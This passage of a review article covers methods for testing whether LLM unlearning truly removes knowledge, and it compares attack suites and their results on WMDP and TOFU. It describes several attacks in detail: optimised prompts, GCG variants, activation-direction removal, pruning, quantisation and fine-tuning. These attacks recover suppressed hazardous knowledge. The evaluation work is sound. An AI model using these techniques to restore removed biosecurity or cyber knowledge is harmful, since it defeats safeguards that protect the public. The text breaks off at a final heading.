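# Standard Attack Suites for Testing Machine Unlearning, and Tampering Attacks as Upper Estimates of Recoverable Knowledge

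## Why unlearned models are tested with attacks

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. A large language model's knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can look up a fact there and delete it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an engineer can find and delete a record, because a training example leaves no separate record in a model's weights.

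Machine unlearning developed around privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Machine learning researchers often take this to cover models trained on the data too, though that reading is disputed. A developer could comply by removing a person's records from the training data and training a new model from scratch, which researchers often call the "gold standard". This is usually far too expensive for today's models, especially if thousands of people ask. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute that edits the existing model and is meant to leave it much like a model trained without the data.

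The uses of unlearning have since widened. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, list private information, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge among its targets. For hazardous knowledge, the usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued that unlearning gives deeper protection, because the knowledge is missing even if a user gets past the model's refusals. That argument holds only if unlearning has actually removed the knowledge.

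### How developers unlearn

The developer assembles a forget set of text containing the knowledge to remove and a retain set of text containing the knowledge to keep. To unlearn hazardous biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from research papers on the topic. They also collected general biology papers as a retain set, but found that the method worked better with Wikipedia text, because material too similar to the forget set risked reteaching the forgotten knowledge.

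Training then lowers the sum of two loss terms, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write as

$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and D_f and D_r for the forget and retain sets. The forget term ℓ_f rewards removing the chosen knowledge, the retain term ℓ_r penalises damage to the rest of the model, and λ sets how much the retain term counts. Unlearning runs can be short. For example, Fan and colleagues used 125 training steps of four passages each on a model with eight billion weights.

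Methods differ mostly in the forget term, and there are two main approaches. One trains the model's outputs away from the forget set. Gradient ascent does this by reversing ordinary training, so that passages in the forget set become less probable under the model. If it runs for too long, it tends to ruin the model altogether, so gradient difference pairs it with ordinary training on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses a loss that flattens out once a passage has become much less likely than it was under the original model, which weakens the training updates before they do too much harm.

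The other approach scrambles the model's internal representations. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a list of numbers, its activations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method of Li and colleagues, trains the model so that forget-set text produces activations close to a random vector u, scaled by a constant c:

$$\ell_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\,\|M_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2$$

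M_θ(x) is the activation at a chosen layer for the passage x. Later layers then receive something close to noise instead of a usable encoding of the topic. Fan and colleagues also describe a smaller family of methods that trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know" or a similar refusal. They asked an NPO model and an RMU model the same multiple-choice biology question, and both picked the same wrong option. In free-form answers, the NPO model repeated a single meaningless fragment and the RMU model wrote a vague phrase unrelated to the question.

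### Suppression and removal

When a model gives a wrong answer after unlearning, the knowledge may have been removed from its weights, or it may only be suppressed, meaning that it is still there but hard to reach. The model's answers can be the same in both cases. (Bogen and colleagues use "suppression" more broadly, to include filters on a model's output.)

An experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference. It used a model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, so the model could not have picked up the facts anywhere else. One question asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The experimenters made the model unlearn ten of the authors until it stopped giving their names. They then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further)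 on questions of the same form about other authors. None of the ten names appeared in this new text, but after a small number of updates the model gave them again.

The new training text could not have supplied those names, so they must have survived in the weights. Yoon and colleagues also fine-tuned on other facts about the ten authors, such as birthplace and occupation. This text includes the names, but at one setting of gradient ascent it restored none of them even after many updates, while the same-form questions restored them quickly. An evaluator who had run only the test with other facts would have reported that the names were removed.

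*Erase or Hide?* (2025) proposes one way that unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it. During unlearning, some neurons, which the paper calls spurious unlearning neurons, learn to block the model from displaying the target knowledge but leave the knowledge itself in place. This change is easier to reach through training than erasure. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), true removal often requires modifying all of a model's parameters, which scales badly and may damage the model's other abilities, so some developers aim for suppression from the outset.

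Whether suppression is enough depends on the purpose. Shankar and colleagues consider it adequate, under standard conditions, against someone who only queries a model to make it reproduce copyrighted text. For hazardous knowledge, they require at least true forgetting, meaning that the model is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They conclude that none of the method families they reviewed achieves this.

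### Measuring what comes back

Most of the evidence on attacks against unlearned hazardous knowledge uses one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and its biology part is called WMDP-Bio. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The test's creators left out the most sensitive information and asked about neighbouring or preliminary knowledge. They read a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. A high score means less, because a model may know the separate facts and still be unable to combine them. The *WMDP* page of Inspect Evals, a UK government library of model evaluations, still offers the same questions and scores them by accuracy.

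Recovery is the rise in that score after an attack. To compare models that lost different amounts in unlearning, it helps to express recovery as a share of the loss:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{score after attack} - \text{score after unlearning}}{\text{original score} - \text{score after unlearning}}$$

A share of zero means the attack recovered nothing, and a share of one means the score returned to its original level.

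In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and then attacked the resulting models. The original model scored 70% on WMDP-Bio, and RMU, one of the eight methods, lowered the score to 26%. The best attack that changed only the prompt raised it to 34%, a recovered share of 8 of the 44 points lost, or 18%. The best attack that altered the model's activations or weights, known as a tampering attack, raised it to 57%, a recovered share of 31 of the 44 points, or 70%.

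The table adds three other methods. Gradient difference is the output-based method described above. ELM trains the model to imitate a novice's answers, and TAR is designed specifically to resist tampering. The shares are calculated from Che and colleagues' rounded scores. The last column gives the model's score from 0 to 1 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality. The original model scored 0.78.

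| Method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Share, prompt | Share, tampering | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 4% | 93% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 18% | 70% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 30% | 102% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 2% | 19% | 0.12 |

ELM's recovered share passes 100% because the attacked model scored a point above the original. Attacks can raise a score for reasons other than recovery. The best prompt attack raised even the original model's score from 70% to 75%, though that model had unlearned nothing. TAR has by far the lowest recovered share, but its MT-Bench score indicates that the model can hardly hold a conversation. A low recovered share therefore means little without a check on utility, the model's performance on everything it should have kept. Poor utility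 does not guarantee resistance either, since gradient difference damaged the model about as badly and attacks still recovered nearly all of the lost score.

The formula also becomes unreliable when unlearning has barely worked. If a method lowers the score only from 70% to 65%, one point of noise in the attacked score changes the recovered share by 20 percentage points.

### Who can change what

Attacks on unlearned models fall into three families, according to what the attacker can change. Input-space attacks change only the input text. Latent-space attacks change the activations while the model runs, but not the weights. Fine-tuning attacks change the weights through a little further training. "Tampering" commonly refers to any attack that changes more than the input, including latent-space attacks, fine-tuning, and pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero.

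An ordinary API lets users send text to a hosted model, so they can mount only input-space attacks. Customers of a fine-tuning service upload training examples and the provider runs the training, so they can change the weights without seeing them, but they cannot change the activations directly. *Erase or Hide?* considers it realistic that a customer who intends no harm might accidentally include a few forget-set examples, or might bring the unlearned knowledge back by fine-tuning on unrelated data. Li and colleagues suggest that the provider could run unlearning *after* a customer's fine-tuning and before serving the resulting model.

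No such check exists once the weights are out, whether the developer published them or someone stole them. The holder can use all three families of attack in private, limited only by budget, and can fine-tune directly on the forgotten subject, which is the threat *DETER* (2026) starts from. The problem is growing, according to *TamperBench* (2026), because the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only several months, and techniques that need little compute have made tampering more accessible. One example is LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the full set of weights. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's reported adversarial testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release did not include tampering. Shankar and colleagues find that most published evaluations of unlearning assume an attacker who can only send queries, and they think this understates the threat for most real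 deployments.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack shows that the model still holds the knowledge it was supposed to lose, but a failed attack is much harder to interpret. Li and colleagues tested an early version of their unlearning method with an automated search for text that would make the model give a forgotten answer. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original model, but on the unlearned model it still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took over seven hours on one graphics processor. They also trained simple classifiers to read the forgotten answers from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. The search covered just one biology question and one cybersecurity question. Li and colleagues called its failure a signal of resilience, which seems to have been a fair description at the time.

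The same paper reports a third test, in which fine-tuning a smaller unlearned model on cybersecurity text restored its lost performance on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The comparison is imperfect because the model is different, but the first two tests most likely failed because they were too weak to recover knowledge that was still there.

Trying more prompts cannot fully close the gap between the worst behavior an evaluator finds and the worst the model can produce. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Che and colleagues note that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. A more effective prompt than any the evaluator has tried may exist, so the worst result found is only a lower bound on the worst possible result.

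Che and colleagues answer with an analogy from safety engineering. Engineers design a building to bear several times its expected load so that it will also survive loads they failed to foresee. Similarly, an evaluator can fine-tune a model even if ordinary users will only be able to send it text. If fine-tuning does not bring the knowledge back, the evaluator has some reason to think that an undiscovered prompt would not either.

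The comparison with buildings is imperfect. A beam that carries three times its working load will also carry the working load, because both are the same kind of force. Prompting and fine-tuning act on a model in different ways, so a model could in principle resist one but not the other. Che and colleagues therefore had to test experimentally whether tampering recovers at least as much knowledge as prompting does.

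## Prompting and latent-space attacks in the proposed suites

Comparing tampering with prompting requires attacks of both kinds. An attack suite is a list of attacks with data and settings fixed in advance, so that evaluators can compare results across models. Several research groups have proposed suites since 2024, but they disagree about which attacks to include and even about what counts as recovery.

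### The first batteries

Developers of early unlearning methods mostly tested them only by questioning the model about the forgotten topic and checking its other abilities. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, surveyed 17 earlier papers and found that none had tried other languages or jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's training), and only one had tried fine-tuning.

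Lynch and colleagues then ran eight tests of their own on a single model, Who's Harry Potter, a version of Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned in 2023 to forget the Harry Potter books. Eldan and Russinovich judged it by a score called Familiarity. GPT-4 reads the model's continuations of Potter-related sentences and gives full credit for details unique to the books and a fifth of that for details merely typical of them. The unlearned model scored 0.09, 77% below the original, so the original must have scored about 0.39.

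Four of the tests were attempts to raise the unlearned model's score again. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian made both models score much lower, and the unlearned model stayed below the original. Two jailbreak prompts raised the unlearned model's score modestly, as did putting the opening lines of the first book or a summary of the series before the question. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, brought the model close to the original's starting score.

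The most damaging result came from changing the questions. The unlearning method had trained the model to replace Potter-specific words with generic ones, and Familiarity counts Potter-specific words, so the metric favored the method. Lynch and colleagues wrote a trivia test of 1,239 questions. With two answer options, the unlearned model scored much closer to the original, and on short written answers it did slightly better. Like Li and colleagues, they trained classifiers, known as probes, on the model's activations. On easy questions, the probes worked as well on the unlearned model as on the original.

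The last two tests checked the unlearning itself. One compared it with instructing Llama-2 to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter, which lowered Familiarity less than unlearning did. The other looked for damage to related topics and found some, for example in English mythology. The battery is broad, but none of its tests searches for a better prompt or alters the model's activations, and all of them concern one small model and one unlearning method.

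Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, studied hazardous knowledge and assumed an attacker with far more access. The attacker has the weights, can change activations while the model runs, and can compare the model with the original or with an approximation of it made by fine-tuning. They consider unlearning to have failed if any method recovers substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training only on text mostly unrelated to the forgotten topic.

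They attacked versions of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, that had been unlearned with RMU or NPO. For comparison, they also attacked a version trained to refuse hazardous questions by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard safety-training method. They took the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so that a refusal would not be mistaken for forgetting. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

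| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pruning | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

The best attack in the table on RMU recovered all the accuracy the model had lost, while the best on NPO recovered about half. More fine-tuning, on 1,000 examples from the retain set, fully restored the lost accuracy of all three models. Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO, but its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, also fell from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU's fell by one point. No attack in the table was strongest against all three models. Removing directions was the best attack on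 RMU, but it did slightly worse than optimised text on NPO.

Łucki and colleagues adapted several of their attacks to the unlearning methods they were testing, so their work is more a demonstration than a fixed set of tests. They reported mainly on biology because unlearning had lowered the cybersecurity scores much less and the results there were noisier. They also did not include ordinary rephrasing among the attacks.

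In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), Doshi and Stickland found that simple prompting strategies raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1750%. A rise of 1750% multiplies a score by 18.5, so the unlearned model must have started at about 5% at most on that benchmark, well below what guessing would score on a four-option test. Łucki and colleagues describe the amount of knowledge recovered as moderate.

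### Common platforms and eight prompting suites

By 2025 researchers were using so many different tests that their results were hard to compare. OpenUnlearning, an open-source toolkit that Dorna, Mekala and colleagues released that year, provides a single interface for unlearning methods, datasets and metrics. It centres on TOFU, the set of questions about fictitious authors that Yoon and colleagues used. Its main metric, Forget Quality, measures how closely the unlearned model's behaviour on the forget set resembles that of a model trained only on the retain set. Another, PrivLeak, estimates whether an observer could tell that the forgotten examples were once in the training data.

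The toolkit also includes two jailbreak templates, but its standard scores come from plain questions, so a model can score well without facing any attack. The toolkit's developers stress-tested the metrics and found none that was both faithful and robust.

Fan and colleagues built their benchmark around WMDP. They ran twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked each resulting model with optimised text, fine-tuning on forget-set passages, fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, and quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. They also had another language model judge what share of each model's free-form answers implied the reference answer. The share was 0.70 for the original model, 0.02 for NPO and 0.16 for RMU. It was 0.38 for ELM, although ELM looked successful on Che and colleagues' multiple-choice test, where it scored 24%.

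ELM had almost no resistance to optimised text. IDK+AP, a refusal-training method, lost almost nothing under the same attack, but it ranked last of the twelve methods on forgetting and utility combined. Across methods, resistance to optimised text was more closely associated with resistance to fine-tuning on forget-set passages than with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because optimised text and forget-set passages both activate the forgotten topic directly. Their suite has only one prompting attack and no latent-space attacks, and they name in-context examples and multi-turn conversations as gaps.

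The broadest set of prompts comes from Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, made it unlearn two of the dataset's fictional authors by four methods, and attacked it with eight suites of prompts. SimNPO is a simplified NPO, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers. Each entry is the percentage of 40 questions on which the attack succeeded, so one question is worth 2.5 percentage points.

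| Suite | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-level instruction | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Appeal to authority | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Hypothetical | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Role-play | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Text completion | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| Direct question | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
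| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| Average | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |

The model that had unlearned nothing averaged 87.5%. The results contrast sharply with Forget Quality, the standard metric, on which three of the four methods scored above 0.9 out of 1. But the direct suite, which does little more than ask the question and request a full factual answer, did nearly as well as the more elaborate suites, so much of the gap seems to appear with direct questions alone.

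It is also unclear how much of this is recovered knowledge. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference it reveals, and any score above 0.2 counts as a success. Gupta and colleagues checked ten answers by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. In one disagreement, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer, and the judge gave the answer 0.739.

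They compare their results with a model trained on all the facts, but they would also need a comparison with a model that never saw the facts to be forgotten. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026), a paper on an unlearning method of that name, suggests that such a model would score well above zero. It reports on a smaller Llama model trained on TOFU without the two authors. The model's answers about them still scored 0.41 on ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much wording an answer shares with the reference answer. The scores from Gupta and colleagues' judge track ROUGE-L closely (a correlation of 0.92), so the judge would probably count many of such a model's answers as successes too. The success rates of 73% to 84% therefore most likely overstate how many facts the attacks recovered.

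Translation again had little effect. Gupta and colleagues asked the same questions in seven other languages, without any adversarial framing, and counted 33 leaks in 1,116 answers. German had the highest rate, at 10%. These rates are not directly comparable with the English ones because they come from a different measure of leakage, which was based on shared wording and never calibrated against human judgement.

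*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) proposes Max-JB, the highest accuracy that any of a diverse set of jailbreak methods achieves. This fits Łucki and colleagues' criterion better than an average does. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) tests gradient ascent, NPO and RMU on WMDP in multi-turn conversations, which none of the batteries above includes.

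### How the prompting attacks search

Every prompting attack searches for text that makes the model reveal what unlearning was supposed to remove. The attacks differ in the source of the candidate text and the signal used to compare candidates.

Rephrasing and role-play attacks use a short list of human-written templates. A template may pose the question as a hypothetical, as multiple choice, or to a persona the model has to play. The only feedback is the final score, so the attacker learns which template worked best but not how to write a better one. These attacks take little compute and need only ordinary user access, but their strength depends on which templates the writer thinks of.

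Gradient-guided search replaces imagination with optimisation. The best-known version is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). In its simplest form, it looks for a string of tokens p that makes the known answers a_i to n questions q_i as probable as possible:

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P_\theta(a_i \mid p, q_i)$$

The search starts from arbitrary tokens. At each step, it uses the gradient of this loss to estimate how replacing each token in p with another would change the loss. It tries a batch of the most promising swaps, keeps the best and repeats. The result often looks like nonsense, and finding it requires the model's weights to compute the gradient.

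Li and colleagues' failed search used GCG, and Łucki and colleagues explain why such searches go wrong against RMU. Once the model detects hazardous content, RMU adds lasting noise to the activations, which corrupts the signal the search depends on. Text placed after the question also comes too late, because the model has already detected the topic. Łucki and colleagues moved the optimised text to the front and gave more weight to the first tokens in the loss, which raised RMU's score from 29.9% to 53.9%. Fan and colleagues later adopted this "enhanced GCG" as their prompting attack. A suite that lists only "GCG" therefore does not specify which version to use, and that choice can decide whether the attack finds anything.

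Other searches use the likelihood of the attack text as a guide. Perplexity measures how improbable a passage is under a language model. A perplexity-based attack builds its text one token at a time from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the candidates that make the target answer most probable. It needs the model's probabilities but no gradients, so each step takes less compute, and the resulting text reads more naturally. However, the search is narrower because it never tries strings that are very improbable under the model.

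Gupta and colleagues used another language model to write the prompts, following a method named REBEL. An unmodified Llama model with eight billion weights rewrites a question, the unlearned model answers, and the judge scores the answer. If the attack fails, the Llama model revises the prompt and tries again. The attack searches over fluent English prompts and needs no access to the unlearned model's weights. But because the judge's score guides the search, flaws in the judge can lead it to favour answers that only look right.

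### Attacks on activations and weights

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. An embedding attack optimises these numbers directly, so it can give the model inputs that correspond to no possible text. Because every prompt is also a point in this larger space, the best possible embedding attack must do at least as well as the best possible prompt of the same length. The attacker can also change embeddings continuously, following the gradient in small steps instead of testing one token swap after another. The optimiser may still miss the best point, so a particular embedding attack can do worse than a particular prompt.

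An attack on hidden activations applies the same idea deeper in the model. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the activation h at a chosen layer ℓ and optimises it against the same loss, with a limit ε on its size:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

The limit on perturbation size matters because a very large perturbation would overwrite the model's computation and leave nothing to recover. Che and colleagues included latent-space perturbations in their 2025 suite of eleven attacks. Fan and colleagues mentioned such perturbations but did not run them.

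Some changes to activations need no optimisation. Łucki and colleagues fed questions based on the forget set to the original and the unlearned model and recorded the activations after each layer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction r for each layer, which approximates what unlearning added. They then removed that direction whenever the unlearned model ran:

$$r_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{unlearned}} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{original}}, \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell - (h_\ell \cdot \hat r_\ell)\,\hat r_\ell$$

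Here r̂ is r scaled to length one. This attack raised RMU to 64.7%, slightly above the original model. RMU is an easy target, probably because its training pushes all forget-set text towards one fixed vector, so most of the change lies along a single direction per layer. NPO trains on outputs and has no such vector, and the same attack raised it only to 45.1%. Łucki and colleagues also describe a version that works without the original model, which an attacker who downloads an unlearned model may not have.

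Reading attacks inspect a model's activations without changing the model. A language model converts its last layer's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, and the attacker picks whichever of A, B, C and D scores highest. On the original Zephyr model, the right answers became readable from layer 19 onwards. On the RMU model, accuracy stayed close to chance at every layer, which is consistent with the failure of Li and colleagues' probes.

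Removing directions from the same model recovered everything, so the knowledge was still there despite the near-chance readings. A reading attack can find an answer only if the model has computed it. RMU's noise seems to prevent that computation while leaving intact the weights that would have produced the answer. The Harry Potter model, however, still computed the answers to easy questions, and the probes could read them.

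Pruning changes the weights without training. Łucki and colleagues gave each neuron two importance scores, one for forget-set text and one for general questions from MMLU. They then set to zero the neurons that mattered only for the forget set, on the reasoning that many of these suppress knowledge in an unlearned model. Removing only 0.9% of the weights for RMU and 2.0% for NPO was enough to raise accuracy by at least ten points in both cases. Deleting more weights should not have restored the knowledge if unlearning had removed it.

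Many users quantise models for ordinary reasons, and the effect varies with the benchmark. On MUSE, a benchmark of memorised books and news, Fan and colleagues found that cutting an NPO model to 4-bit precision raised its score on the forgotten books from 2.1 to 30.3 out of 100. The RMU model's score fell from 24.4 to 8.2, but its score on the retained material also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, so quantisation had mostly damaged the model. On WMDP, accuracy barely changed for either method, so an evaluator who tested quantisation only there would have missed the NPO result.

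### One change for every question

GCG's loss function contains the correct answers, which makes its results hard to interpret. If an attacker optimises a separate string for each question, the string can encode which option to pick. Identifying one option out of four takes two bits of information, and a single token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry almost 15. Such an attack could in principle take any model to a near-perfect score, even one that had never encountered the topic, and the score would then measure the attacker's knowledge.

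A universal attack avoids this by applying the same change to every question. Łucki and colleagues optimised a piece of text on six WMDP questions that the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had not, then placed it before each of the 1,273 biology questions. RMU's score rose by 24 points, or roughly 300 more correct answers. The six questions used in the search can account for at most six of these, and the text cannot contain answers to the other questions, so the rest must have come from the model.

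The same reasoning applies to several other attacks. Role-play templates contain no answers. Łucki and colleagues derived the directions they removed from questions that GPT-4 wrote about the forget-set papers, and they used the same directions for all of WMDP. By contrast, Gupta and colleagues' procedure rewrites one question at a time, using feedback from a judge trained on the answers. The rewriting model has not seen those answers, so it cannot supply them, but repeated attempts give the unlearned model several chances to guess. Some of the answers are easy to guess. Gupta and colleagues' featured example of a successful attack recovers the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, Kuwait City, and one of the ten answers they checked by hand concerns whether he is male. Another prompt recovered the literary prize he had won, which is harder to attribute to luck.

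Even a universal change might only improve the model's test-taking, for instance by making it better at ruling out implausible options. The best prompt attack in Che and colleagues' experiments did raise the score of a model that had unlearned nothing. Łucki and colleagues noticed that their optimised text could bring back fluent conversation in an RMU model whose answers to WMDP questions were often wrong and overconfident. Picking the right option is evidence that a model has knowledge, but not that it can explain what it knows.

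A universal attack can miss knowledge that a separate search for each question would reach, because different questions may need different changes. An evaluator can narrow this gap by searching on more questions, as long as those questions are excluded from the final score.

### What a pass on prompts alone is worth

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues provide a good test of how much a pass on prompts alone can tell an evaluator. BLADE makes the model uncertain about forget-set text. For each token position t, it compares the entropy H of the model's prediction p_t, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its bets over the vocabulary, with a set fraction τ of the maximum, which is log V for a vocabulary of V tokens:

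$$\ell_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\ \tau \log V - H(p_t)\big)$$

N is the number of tokens. Once the model is uncertain enough about a token, that token's term becomes zero and no longer affects training, which avoids the runaway damage of gradient ascent. Between these steps, BLADE repairs the model on the retain set.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested models trained on TOFU with four attacks they class as black-box, meaning that the attacker works only with inputs and outputs. They rephrased the questions, used the two jailbreak templates from OpenUnlearning, searched with GCG for text to add after the question, and tried to infer from the model's behaviour whether the forgotten examples had been in its training data. GCG normally needs gradients, so it fits the black-box label only loosely. BLADE resisted all four attacks. Jailbreaks succeeded least often against it in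 every setting, and it was the best or close to the best method against GCG.

When they fine-tuned the model on the original forget data, its performance degraded. They call this a strictly stronger threat model, since the attacker needs both the weights and the forgotten text. That is correct, and part of the rise may be the model learning the text afresh. But BLADE's own design gives a separate reason to think that the knowledge had survived. It never edits the original weights W₀. All the unlearning sits in a small LoRA add-on, the product of two narrow matrices B and A, scaled by a constant:

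$$W' = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

On a model with seven billion weights, the add-on is about 0.2% of the parameters. Switching it off restores the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues present as a practical advantage because developers can then undo an unlearning request. It also means that the model underneath still contains everything it had learned about the authors, and none of the four attacks revealed this.

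The scores before any attack hint at the same thing. On the two forgotten authors, a model retrained without them gave the right answer an average probability of 0.17, because some answers are easy to guess, while BLADE's model gave it 0.002. A model that had never learned about the authors would not score so far below the retrained one, which suggests that the add-on steers away from the right answers.

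For a company that serves the model only through an API, four failed attacks are useful evidence, though the suite lacks a search tailored to BLADE. Łucki and colleagues had to redesign GCG before it worked on RMU, and a standard GCG search that adds text after the question may be just as poorly suited to a model trained towards uncertainty. If the company publishes the weights, the four results have almost no bearing on what an attacker can recover. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that training stops when it has moved the model just far enough to hide the forgotten text, leaving no margin of safety, and they propose adding an attacker to the training process to create one.

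## How fine-tuning brings unlearned knowledge back

BLADE failed only one of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker minimises the usual loss for predicting the next token, with no term aimed at the unlearning method. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) attacked models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge by five different methods, and fine-tuning with this loss brought the content back for all five.

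### Setting up the attack

The evaluator first chooses the training text. The forget set is the most direct choice, but a real attacker may have only a fragment of it, public articles on the same subject, the retain set, or unrelated text. These weaker sources can be more informative, because the model cannot have learned the answers from text that lacks them. Hu and colleagues call recovery from such text benign relearning.

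The evaluator then decides which weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains only an add-on made from two narrow matrices, B and A, like the one in BLADE. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. B normally starts at zero, so the attacked model initially behaves exactly like the unlearned model.

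A rank-8 LoRA update can change a matrix's output along at most eight directions. If unlearning changed the model along many more directions than that, a LoRA attack could fail where full fine-tuning would succeed.

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and the amount of text and the number of passes through it (epochs) set the number of steps. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) use one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00001 by default. Their shortest attack takes about 30 minutes on a model with one billion weights.

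Finally, the evaluator tests the model again, on questions that the training text does not answer. Hu and colleagues built such a test from TOFU, using Phi-1.5, a small model that had unlearned ten of the fictitious authors by gradient ascent. For each author, they kept one book title in the relearning text and removed all mention of the others. They then asked the attacked model for the missing titles. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been light, and less often against models that had been through more unlearning steps.

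To rule out that the text gave the titles away, they used the same text to fine-tune a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never been trained on TOFU. This copy produced none of the missing titles after 30, 48 or 60 steps. The unlearned model succeeded on 40% of the tests after 30 steps, 30% after 48 and 20% after 60. Only its first training on TOFU can explain the difference. Its success rate fell with further training because it began to overfit, producing titles that resembled the one in its training text. An evaluator who tested the model only after 60 steps would have measured half the recovery seen after 30.

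*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses another way to separate training from testing, following a protocol that Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed in 2024. The forget set is split 80/20 into two parts that share as little information as possible. The model unlearns both parts, the attacker fine-tunes it on the larger one, and the evaluator tests it only on the smaller one.

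The form of the test also matters. For WMDP, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write general background paragraphs related to the questions and used a language model to filter out any that contained answers. They then attacked a Zephyr model unlearned with RMU and tested it on both the usual multiple-choice questions and free-form answers, which a judge model scored from 1 to 10.

| Zephyr model | Multiple choice | Free-form score |
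|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.8% | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 30.9% | 1.89 |
| After fine-tuning | 48.1% | 2.24 |
| After resetting the altered layer and fine-tuning | 40.3% | 4.84 |

Fine-tuning recovered 83% of the lost multiple-choice score but only 9% of the lost free-form score, and most of the attacked model's written answers repeated a single token. When Hu and colleagues zeroed the weights of the layer that RMU had corrupted and then fine-tuned the model, they recovered 73% of the lost free-form score but only 45% of the lost multiple-choice score. An evaluator who ran only one of these attacks with one kind of question could therefore have reported anywhere from 9% to 83% recovery.

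### Why a little training is enough

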